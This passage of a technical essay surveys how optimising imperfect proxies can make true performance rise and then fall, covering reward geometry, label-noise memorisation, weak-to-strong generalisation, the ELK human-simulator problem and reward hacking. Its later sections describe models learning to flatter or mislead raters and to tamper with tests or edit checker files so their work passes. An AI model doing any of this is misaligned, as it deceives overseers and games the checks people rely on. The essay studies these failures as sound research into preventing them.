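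Karwowski and colleagues give a condition for such a fall. The angle between the proxy and the true reward must be larger than the angle between the proxy and the boundary's normal, the direction pointing straight out through the boundary. In the example these angles are about 53 and 27 degrees. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the true reward were simply y, it would be 63 degrees from the proxy, yet it would keep rising along the edge. For a path that turns along a single face, the exact condition is

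cos θ < cos α × cos φ,

where θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward, α is the angle between the proxy and the normal, and φ is the angle between the true reward and the normal.

In larger problems, the path meets one boundary after another and may turn at each. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. As this gain shrinks, the path runs closer to a right angle with the proxy, so a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make the true reward fall. They use this result to decide when to stop training.

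To find out how common the decline is, they generated grid worlds, grid worlds with a cliff, random environments and branching trees. In each one they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and most of the drops were small. In separate runs on random environments, proxies at a wider angle from the true reward tended to produce larger drops (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks (−0.34), while the number of states made no significant difference.

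The 19.3% figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often language models would show the same decline. They also calculated a separate policy for each strength of optimisation, using an exact method that only works in small environments, rather than following one network through training.

The researcher John Wentworth raised a broader objection in the comments on a forum post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within d of the true value for every outcome, the outcome with the highest proxy score has a true value within 2d of the best possible. A severe decline therefore requires a large error somewhere, usually in situations that nobody considered when choosing the proxy. One of his examples is a British bounty on dead snakes, which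 led people to farm snakes.

A member of the team largely agreed. The angle they use to compare rewards gives equal weight to every state and action, so two rewards that agree closely on the states current policies visit can still be far apart by this measure. Wentworth's point is compatible with the geometry, because the proxy's errors determine how much harm is possible, while the boundaries influence when an optimiser starts to do it. In the example, the proxy was wrong about flattery from the start, but the error dominated only once checking could not increase any further.

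### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proposed a model in which the limit is a shared resource. It describes the world by L attributes that people value, and makes the following assumptions:

- People's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The proxy is also continuous, but it rises with only some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
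- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost that rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimiser moves continuously through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value.

They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

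Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. They found that true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, and that every pair of attributes they could put in the proxy eventually led to a loss of true utility.

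For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and no attribute can go below 0. True utility, the sum of the four, starts at 16. If the optimiser first uses up the spare resources, revenue and engagement rise to about 3.7 each and utility reaches 19.5. After that, revenue and engagement can rise only if diversity and well-being fall. Utility keeps rising until all four attributes equal 5, where it reaches 20, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to 0.

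The decline begins some time after the optimiser reaches the resource limit, because the trade-off between revenue and diversity changes gradually. Resource use grows with the square of each attribute, so an extra unit of revenue uses more resources when revenue is already high. Giving up diversity for revenue raises utility while revenue is below diversity and lowers it afterwards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity. Losses of this kind arise when sensitivity shrinks as an attribute grows.

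They also prove a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of this type and every omitted attribute, optimisation eventually leaves utility at or below u if that attribute can fall low enough.

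In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong to explain the decline. Neth's example has two attributes, x and y, neither of which can go below 0. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which lowers utility for someone who started at (3, 3) but raises it slightly for someone who started at (2, 2). The condition is too weak because it holds in both cases. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although such functions can produce the same decline.

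Neth proposes a simpler condition that guarantees optimisation ends below the starting level of true utility: some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the start. Unlearning, however, requires true utility to rise and then fall. Neth's condition allows utility to fall from the first step, so it does not guarantee unlearning. Unlearning can also happen without a net loss. From (2, 2), an optimiser that raises x and leaves y alone reaches (4, 2), where true utility is 6, before trading y away and ending at 4.25. This would count as unlearning even though the final state is better than the first.

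In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom similarly concluded that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI.

A proxy can also cause harm even when it leaves nothing out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets two railway switches. The agent values three of the four settings correctly but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash. The paper proves that when people consider no state perfect, an error about a single state can be enough to make unlimited optimisation end in the worst state. The proof shows that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

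### When valued things are hard to separate

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends on the optimiser being able to vary each attribute separately, limited only by resources. Real agents choose actions that each affect many attributes at once. A recommender that has only learned to find well-made videos will tend to raise engagement and well-being together. To raise engagement while lowering well-being, it has to discover something like clickbait. The more valued things a proxy includes, the harder it usually is to improve all of them while damaging those it leaves out.

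The harm from a given proxy therefore depends on the optimiser's capability. Suppose a recommender chooses video quality, q, between 0 and 1, and an amount of clickbait, c, between 0 and a limit set by its skill. Engagement is q + c and well-being is q − 2c. The proxy is engagement, while the true objective is engagement plus well-being, or 2q − c. With no skill at clickbait, the recommender maximises the proxy at q = 1 and gets the best possible true score, 2. If it can reach c = 0.5, the true score falls to 1.5, and if it can reach c = 3, the true score falls to −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by doing nothing.

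Since models become more capable as they train, this could make the true score rise and then fall within a single run. If a recommender learned about quality first and clickbait later, its true score would climb to 2 and then drop. However, greater capability may help developers learn more accurate proxies from people. Whether proxies improve quickly enough to keep up with the models is an empirical question.

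Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result for agents that maximise a fixed reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, while a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent that managed an energy grid by acting at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted, let alone cause substantial harm. The result compares agents of different capability, so it supports the idea of a decline within one training run only by analogy.

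Another weakness of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is that it assumes trade-offs. Raising any attribute uses more resources, so once resources run out, improving one attribute requires reducing another. In reality, some improvements don't require giving up anything people value, and an optimiser may leave an omitted attribute alone if changing it would not help the proxy. The theorem shows what happens when trade-offs are unavoidable, but not how often they are.

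### Treating means as ends

Even a proxy that includes the right goal can fail badly if it also rewards progress towards that goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that confuse the reward of a state with its value, meaning the future reward that an agent can expect from there. Apart from shifting and rescaling, such a proxy is

(1 − w) × reward + w × value,

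where w is the degree of confusion.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can move on to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state. It can also stay in the common or the intermediate state indefinitely. The best policy always tries to move on, and with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 it earns an average reward of 1.12 per step.

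The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the goal. A proxy that confuses reward with value therefore gives it a bonus, which the agent can collect at every step by staying there. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion w, however small, the policy that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state forever if M is large enough and ε small enough, earning −1 per step, the worst possible result. The w needed is about 13% when M = 20 and ε = 1/15, but only about 0.2% when M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001.

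Such a small error matters because of the polytope's shape. The agent can be at the goal only a small fraction of the time, so the achievable frequencies form a very flat triangle. A slight tilt in the proxy moves its maximum from the corner where the agent keeps returning to the goal to the corner where it never leaves the intermediate state.

This theorem describes only the final policy, but in the example the true average can also rise during training before it falls. With M = 20, ε = 1/15 and w = 20%, a starting policy that moves on half the time in both states has a true average of 0.55. Gradient ascent on the proxy, which adjusts the two probabilities of moving on, at first mainly makes the policy leave the common state more often. This raises the true average to about 0.9. Once the policy always tries to leave the common state, the proxy can increase further only if the policy stays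 longer in the intermediate state, which lowers the true average to −1.

Human feedback can cause this kind of confusion. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they may prefer one because of where it seems to lead. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way, but the learning method assumes they judge only the immediate reward, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

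Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist their compulsions for a minute but never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more proxy reward.

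A task is vulnerable when the agent can only rarely return to high-reward states and can easily return to low-reward states that lead to them. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of confusion to be too restrictive for real settings.

### How well the assumptions fit neural networks

Some of these assumptions hold for any network. Its output probabilities for a prompt must add up to one, so it cannot keep increasing a good behaviour indefinitely. Expected reward is also linear in those probabilities, however complicated the network is. The shared limits can also occur in practice. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the model in effect traded the answer line, which the proxy ignored, for extra length, which the proxy rewarded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts much the same trade-off.

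Steepest ascent on the frequencies fits much less well. In the earlier example with three behaviours (failing, solving and a shortcut), it would first move probability from failing to the shortcut. The chance of solving would stay at 0.39 until the chance of failing reached zero, and then fall to zero as well, so the true score would never rise. Under the policy family π_β, the true score first climbs to 0.72, because π_β changes each probability in proportion to its current size and a rare shortcut therefore grows slowly at first. Policy-gradient training also learns more slowly from behaviours that the model rarely tries. A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* likewise warned that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike ascent on these frequencies.

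Networks also approach a boundary gradually, because their usual output function never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In the checking and flattery example, the true reward under π_β rises from 0.5 to a peak of about 1.09, compared with 1.25 under steepest ascent, and then drifts down towards 1. This decline is smaller than the one under steepest ascent and has no sharp corner.

The polytope and resource models also leave out a network's use of the same parameters for many prompts. An update that increases flattery on personal questions may change how the network handles hard problems, even if the network was already checking its work every time. Training can therefore damage a good behaviour that the proxy still rewards, which steepest ascent in the two-dimensional example would never do.

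## Learning the supervisor's mistakes after learning the right rule

Unlearning also occurs in supervised learning when the proxy is agreement with labels, some of which are wrong. A model often first learns the rule that most of the labels follow, and at that stage it answers correctly even on mislabeled examples. With more training it learns the wrong labels too, so its agreement with the labels keeps rising while its accuracy against the truth falls.

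The usual explanation is that mislabelled examples come to produce larger gradients than correctly labelled ones, which is true but not enough to make accuracy fall. The standard loss for this kind of training, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. Each example's gradient with respect to the model's output has size 1 − p. Correctly labelled examples therefore produce large gradients at first and almost none once the model fits them, while the gradients from mislabelled examples grow as the model becomes more confident of the true label.

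### Ninety correct labels and ten wrong ones

Suppose someone labels 100 photos as cats or dogs and gets 10 of them wrong. The model has one parameter, which controls how strongly it follows the correct rule, and it gives the true answer the same probability p on every photo. With logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the correct labels push the parameter up with a total strength of 90(1 − p), and the wrong labels push it down with a strength of 10p. These strengths are 45 and 5 at p = 0.5, and 18 and 8 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.9 both are 9, so training stops.

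The wrong labels have kept the model from becoming certain, but the probability p rose from 0.5 to 0.9 without ever falling. The model still picks the right animal in all 100 photos, even though each mislabelled photo now pulls nine times as hard as each correctly labelled one. For accuracy to fall, the model must also be able to treat the mislabelled photos differently from the rest.

Suppose the 10 mislabelled photos are the blurred ones, and a second parameter changes the model's answers only on blurred photos. Both parameters start at zero. The table shows gradient descent on the average loss with very small steps. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

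| Training time | Proxy loss | Probability of the true answer, sharp photos | Probability of the true answer, blurred photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 39 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

The correct labels outweigh the wrong ones on the shared parameter throughout training, so the model keeps growing more confident on sharp photos. Only the wrong labels act on the second parameter, and they push it steadily down. At first the shared parameter rises faster than the second one falls, so the model improves on blurred photos too. Once the sharp photos are nearly fitted, the second parameter falls faster than the shared one rises, and after time 39 the model gets every blurred photo wrong.

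The model also gets new blurred photos wrong, because they use the same parameter. If one new photo in ten is blurred, accuracy on new photos drops from 100% to 90%, which is how accurate the labeller was. A model that copies its labeller perfectly is exactly as accurate as the labeller on photos of the same kind, so a model that starts out more accurate can get worse, but only down to the labeller's accuracy. In the earlier example with three behaviours, by contrast, the true score fell almost to zero.

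If the 10 mislabelled photos instead have nothing in common, the model can learn the wrong labels only by memorising each photo, which we can represent with one private parameter per photo. The pull on each private parameter comes from a single photo, so it is p rather than the 10p on the blur parameter. Memorising therefore takes much longer. New photos have no private parameters, so accuracy on them stays at 100%, and the model ends up wrong only on the 10 mislabelled training photos.

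### Early learning and memorisation

Parameters in real networks are neither wholly shared nor wholly private. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, showed that a simple linear classifier is already enough to produce both phases. Their data form two round clusters in d dimensions, centred on a vector v and its opposite, −v. They replace each label with a coin toss with probability Δ, so about Δ/2 of the labels end up wrong, and they train the classifier by gradient descent on cross-entropy. They assume that the clusters are tight enough and that d divided by the number of examples n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. As n and d grow, the following then holds with probability approaching one:

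- Up to some step T, each update stays well correlated with v, the direction that separates the true classes. Accuracy on the mislabelled training examples rises from about 50% to over 99.99%.
- Over the same steps, the pull of the correctly labelled examples shrinks and the pull of the mislabelled ones grows.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier reproduces every label, so its accuracy on the mislabelled examples falls to zero.

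The condition on d plays the same role as the extra parameters in the photo example. Early in training, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, and since most labels are correct, it points roughly along v. Later the gradient turns towards directions at right angles to v. With enough such directions, the classifier can single out each mislabelled example. If 10% of the labels are wrong, d has to exceed 90% of the number of examples.

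Liu and colleagues point out that the same factor, the model's probability minus the label, multiplies each example's gradient in a deep network. They trained ResNet-34, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs and later predicted their wrong labels. To test their explanation, they added a term to the loss that keeps the correctly labelled examples' contribution to the gradient large and cancels much of the contribution from mislabelled ones. At the same noise level, test accuracy was 89.2% with this term and 81.9% without it.

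Researchers now work on the assumption that networks learn clean examples first. *ChronoSelect* (2025) notes that many methods for noisy data treat an example as probably correctly labeled if its loss stays small.

The theorem covers mislabelled training examples but not new ones, so evidence about new cases has to come from experiments. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports one with multilayer perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network) and between 20% and 80% of the labels corrupted. After five epochs, or passes through the data, the networks predicted the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples at the lowest noise level and 83% at the highest. They had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels by then, but at least 96% by epoch 200. Accuracy on new cases peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and then declined.

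Memorisation began only around epochs 10 to 12, after test accuracy had peaked, which doesn't quite fit the simplest explanation. The photo example suggests a possible reason. The probability of the true answer on blurred photos starts falling long before the model's answer changes, and during that interval the model's answers on new borderline cases could change.

In other experiments, networks memorised wrong labels without getting worse on new cases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some with wrong answers. For example, the label for 3012 + 2473 might be 7143. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct sum, here 5485, for almost all the mislabelled problems, although they had never seen it as the label. They then memorised the wrong answers, yet their accuracy on new problems was near perfect at the end of training. Private parameters would produce this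 result. So a model that fits wrong labels, even all of them, has not necessarily unlearned the rule.

Networks do not always learn the right rule first, either. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also studied arithmetic with wrong labels, but computed each update from the whole training set. The networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, and a three-layer network did the same on images of handwritten digits. The paper attributes this to a larger gradient per mislabelled example at the start of training. Most training uses small random batches, so the usual order may well be more common in practice, but it depends on the training method.

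### Strong models with weak supervisors

Random label errors are a poor model of a human supervisor's mistakes, which usually have reasons behind them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a more realistic source of errors in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small language model in place of the people. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer.

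They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model, or student, recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling here is the accuracy of the same large model when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

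Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. The largest ones often recovered over half the gap on the language benchmarks, though on the preference task the figure was usually around 10%. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned to represent the task during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, so training on the weak labels only has to draw out what it knows.

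When the student was far more capable than the supervisor, however, its true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it could not have been memorising individual examples. It was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors and applying them to new cases, as with the blurred photos. When the two models were closer in ability, accuracy typically rose throughout.

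Burns and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy the models lost in later training. On the preference task, stopping at the peak of true accuracy recovered around 5 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. On the language benchmarks, it recovered 15 points more than training to the end and 10 points more than stopping at the peak of agreement with the weak labels. Nobody could stop at the peak of true accuracy in a real application, because finding it requires the correct answers. The optimiser's curse may also make the lost accuracy look slightly larger than it was.

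Agreement between the two models is further evidence of copying. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Students agreed more often than that, so they must have shared some of its mistakes. However, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even without early stopping and despite their greater capacity to fit the labels.

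### The kind of error matters more than the number

Burns and colleagues tested directly whether errors have to be learnable. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's errors. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some of them at random to match the supervisor's error rate. The student trained on these labels was substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

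When the comparison was repeated with full fine-tuning, labels from a real weak model often led to improvement and then overfitting. Overfitting came much sooner when all the errors were on the longest prompts, which are easy to recognise. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout.

The most extreme version added a sentence to each prompt that gave the weak model's answer. Copying the supervisor was then trivial, and the share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The error rate was again unchanged, so the drop can only be because the errors were easier to predict.

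These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose network did learn random errors. The number of passes through the data probably explains the difference. A network that sees the same mislabelled photograph dozens of times can memorise it, but a student that sees each example once can learn only errors that follow a pattern. Patterned errors also do more damage, because the model carries them over to new cases.

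Later work mostly supports the importance of stopping early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds and concludes from them that the strong model should not be trained too much. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds, in theory and experiments, that a well-pretrained student quickly overtakes its supervisor and then stops improving. In the experiments, further training slowly brought the student back towards the supervisor's level. A poorly pretrained student never overtook its supervisor, so it had much less to unlearn.

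*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the improvement as temporary. In its simplified model of a network, the student learns each part of the true pattern at its own speed and picks up the supervisor's errors more slowly. The best time to stop training is between learning a part and picking up the errors, but that time differs from part to part. A student that has to learn several parts may therefore have no single good stopping time. If the supervisor could not represent some part of the pattern, the student cannot recover that part no matter when it stops.

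When a strong model learns from a weak one, its performance commonly peaks and then declines, but the decline is not inevitable, so early stopping is not always necessary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that an early-stopped student can fit all the correctly labelled training examples, but adds that a student in its setting can surpass its supervisor without stopping early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping, greater capacity and different regularisation among the advantages that theorists have given the student, and studies students trained to convergence.

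### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

When people supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, their beliefs take the place of the weak labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows a picture of it. The predictor forecasts that picture correctly, so it must represent the tampering in some form, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

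The designers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the answers for training, in situations they think they understand. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own picture of the world and puts it into human terms.
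- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people are right. When people are wrong, the label matches the human simulator's answer, so any such mistake in the training data gives the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator. In the photo example, the direct translator corresponds to the correct rule, and the human simulator corresponds to that rule plus its exception for blurred photos.

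How much lower the human simulator's loss is than the direct translator's depends on whether people's mistakes are predictable. Suppose people answer 10% of the questions wrongly. If the mistakes are random, the best any reporter can do is give the true answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.33, and the direct translator can do this too. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the reporter can detect, the human simulator can predict every label and reduce its loss to zero, while the direct translator's loss can't go below 0.33. With patterned mistakes on only one question in a thousand, the difference shrinks to 0.008.

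Christiano and colleagues treat human error as a secondary obstacle, though they acknowledge that some writers regard it as the core one. They argue that if training has a built-in tendency to find the direct translator, a small enough number of mistakes should not prevent it from doing so. For example, if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also think designers could remove many mistakes, for instance by training another AI to point out how a person might be wrong.

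They worry more about what happens with perfect labels, when the two reporters have exactly the same loss. Training might then settle on whichever is simpler or faster to compute, which could be the human simulator if the predictor's picture of the world is much more complicated than a person's. In that case the reporter would never have been truthful, and there would be nothing to unlearn. So their argument gives a reason why a truthful reporter might not last, but no reason to expect one early in training. The experiments of Burns and colleagues give some reason to expect one, since their students often did learn the truth first.

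### Honesty under mistaken evaluators

Ajeya Cotra's argument the following year, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, does include an order of events. Cotra imagines a company that trains a powerful model called Alex with reinforcement learning on human ratings. Where the raters hold a false belief and Alex knows better, the honest answer earns less reward than the answer they expect. In one of Cotra's examples, the Catholic Church trains such a model in the 1400s, and the model would have earned more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

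Cotra argues that complete honesty can at best earn as much reward as telling raters what they want to hear, and only if no training situation rewards a convincing falsehood. Early in training, while Alex understands little about its situation, a drive to help people would raise its reward. Once Alex can tell where the raters go wrong, acting on that drive straightforwardly would lower its reward. Training would then push Alex either to abandon the drive or to stop acting on it openly. If Alex kept the drive but behaved just like a model that cared only about reward, no one could tell from the scores which had happened.

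Cotra's argument also depends on errors that the model can predict. In the essay's *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes, she considers whether a company could make errors cancel out by using raters with very different knowledge and biases. She expects this to help somewhat, because a model that cannot tell who is rating it has less reason to cater to any one person's biases. But she thinks a capable model could often guess what sort of person is rating it, and that some weaknesses, such as liking flattery, are nearly universal. Even if the company used the best-informed raters available, the model could learn the mistakes they still make.

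It is very plausible that many human errors are systematic, since most of a society can hold the same false belief. It is harder to know how easily models will learn these errors. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate this. Their students had no pretraining in imitating small language models, but future models will have learned from huge amounts of human writing and should be very good at predicting what people think. If so, copying the supervisor would be closer to the experiment with the answer in the prompt, and the finding that larger students copied fewer errors would offer little reassurance.

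Even so, the evidence from labels supports a narrower conclusion than Cotra's. In the photo example, the model learned an exception for blurred photos and kept following the rule for the rest. A model that learns its raters' errors in this way would give false answers where the raters are wrong, and its accuracy on similar questions would fall no lower than theirs. Cotra expects the model to adopt a general strategy of maximising reward and to follow it even in new situations where the raters have little control. An accuracy curve on the training task cannot show whether the model would do this.

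Supervised training and reinforcement learning also differ in how the wrong answer reaches the model. In supervised training, the mislabelled example contains the wrong answer, and each update on it makes that answer more likely, whether or not the model would ever have produced it. In reinforcement learning, raters can reward a flattering falsehood only after the model has produced one. Cotra's argument therefore also requires the model to come up with such falsehoods, either by reasoning about its raters or by chance.

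## Shortcuts that displace the intended strategy in reinforcement learning

A shortcut that the base policy rarely uses has little influence on reinforcement learning at first, but it can displace the intended strategy even when the scorer gives both the same reward. Suppose a coding model earns 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise, and it can also earn 1 by tampering with the tests. The model's attempts to write a correct program sometimes fail, while tampering nearly always works, so tampering earns more on average. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace much reward hacking to scorers like this one, which give very different behaviours the same score.

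### How a rare shortcut takes over

Let h be the probability that the model takes the shortcut, and suppose it otherwise tries the intended strategy. The shortcut always earns 1, and the intended strategy earns 1 with probability q. In an idealised update (natural policy gradient, applied to the choice of strategy), each strategy's share grows at a relative rate equal to its own mean reward minus the policy's overall mean. Biologists call this rule the replicator equation and use it for competing types in a population. The overall mean cancels when we compare the two strategies, which leaves

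d/dt log(h / (1 − h)) = 1 − q.

The left side is the growth rate of the shortcut's log-odds. The right side is the failure rate of the intended strategy, so the shortcut becomes more likely only because the intended strategy sometimes fails. In the earlier example with three behaviours, the shortcut took over because it scored 2 and solving scored 1. Here the shortcut can take over even if it scores the same as a successful solution, because the policy controls whether the model attempts the task but not whether the attempt succeeds.

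A shortcut that starts with a 1% share has initial log-odds of about −4.6, and its share equals that of the intended strategy when the log-odds reach zero. This takes about 11.5 units of training (steps multiplied by step size, as before) if q is 0.6, and 46 units if q is 0.9. Making the shortcut ten times rarer at the start adds only 5.8 units in the first case and 23 in the second.

The true score is (1 − h)q, since only honest attempts count. It can rise at first because the model is also getting better at the task, which raises q. It starts to fall when the relative growth rate of q drops below h(1 − q). In the table, h starts at 0.01 and q starts at 0.3. The gap between q and its ceiling of 0.9 shrinks at a rate of 20% per unit of training.

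| Training | Success rate of honest attempts (q) | Shortcut share (h) | True score | Mean proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 10% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 16% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 27% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 59% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.99 |

The true score peaks when the model still makes an honest attempt 84% of the time, and drops below its starting level after about 23 units. The model's ability to do the task, q, rises throughout, even as the true score collapses. Real networks may not keep this ability.

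### How closely real training follows this model

In the model, training is a choice among strategies whose success rates change slowly. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) reported a similar result in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, after training language models on arithmetic and harder mathematics with an accurate checker. They sorted the models' reasoning into patterns, such as checking after each step or only at the end. Training shifted the models towards the patterns with the highest success rates, while each pattern's success rate often stayed about the same.

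*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) deliberately set up competing strategies in a small model, Gemma 3 1B, by fine-tuning it to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. The questions were identical except for a label, A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. The model could still answer the B questions, since it was answering the same ones when they were labelled A.

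How fast a rare strategy grows depends on the update rule. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO as moving probability from below-average to above-average behaviours, and derives the replicator equation as the small-step limit of a related update with a KL penalty. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse ordinary gradient ascent and prove that it also eventually removes every strategy that earns less than the best one. Under their equations for two strategies, however, the shortcut's log-odds grow at 2h(1 − h)(1 − q). When the shortcut has a 1% share, this is about fifty times slower than under the idealised update. From there, the shortcut takes 135 time units to reach parity at q = 0.6 and 541 at q = 0.9.

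An experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives a rough test of the two rules. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The table shows how many steps it took for half the stories to contain the word, alongside each rule's prediction. Both predictions are scaled to match the result for "forgotten".

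| Word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% | Idealised update | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 29 | 421 |

The idealised update fits the two more common words but is too fast for the rest, while the ordinary gradient is far too slow for all of them. Sampling probably explains part of the delay for rare words. Each step used 128 stories, so "Tuesday" would at first have appeared in only about one batch in five, and training cannot reward a word that does not appear. The lowest frequencies are also uncertain, because they match what one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories would give. Every word eventually spread or was about to, and Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a shortcut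 but does not make it safe.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes the displacement easy to measure. The model receives a few numbers and has to combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by finding a correct expression, changing the problem into an easier one, or changing the test.

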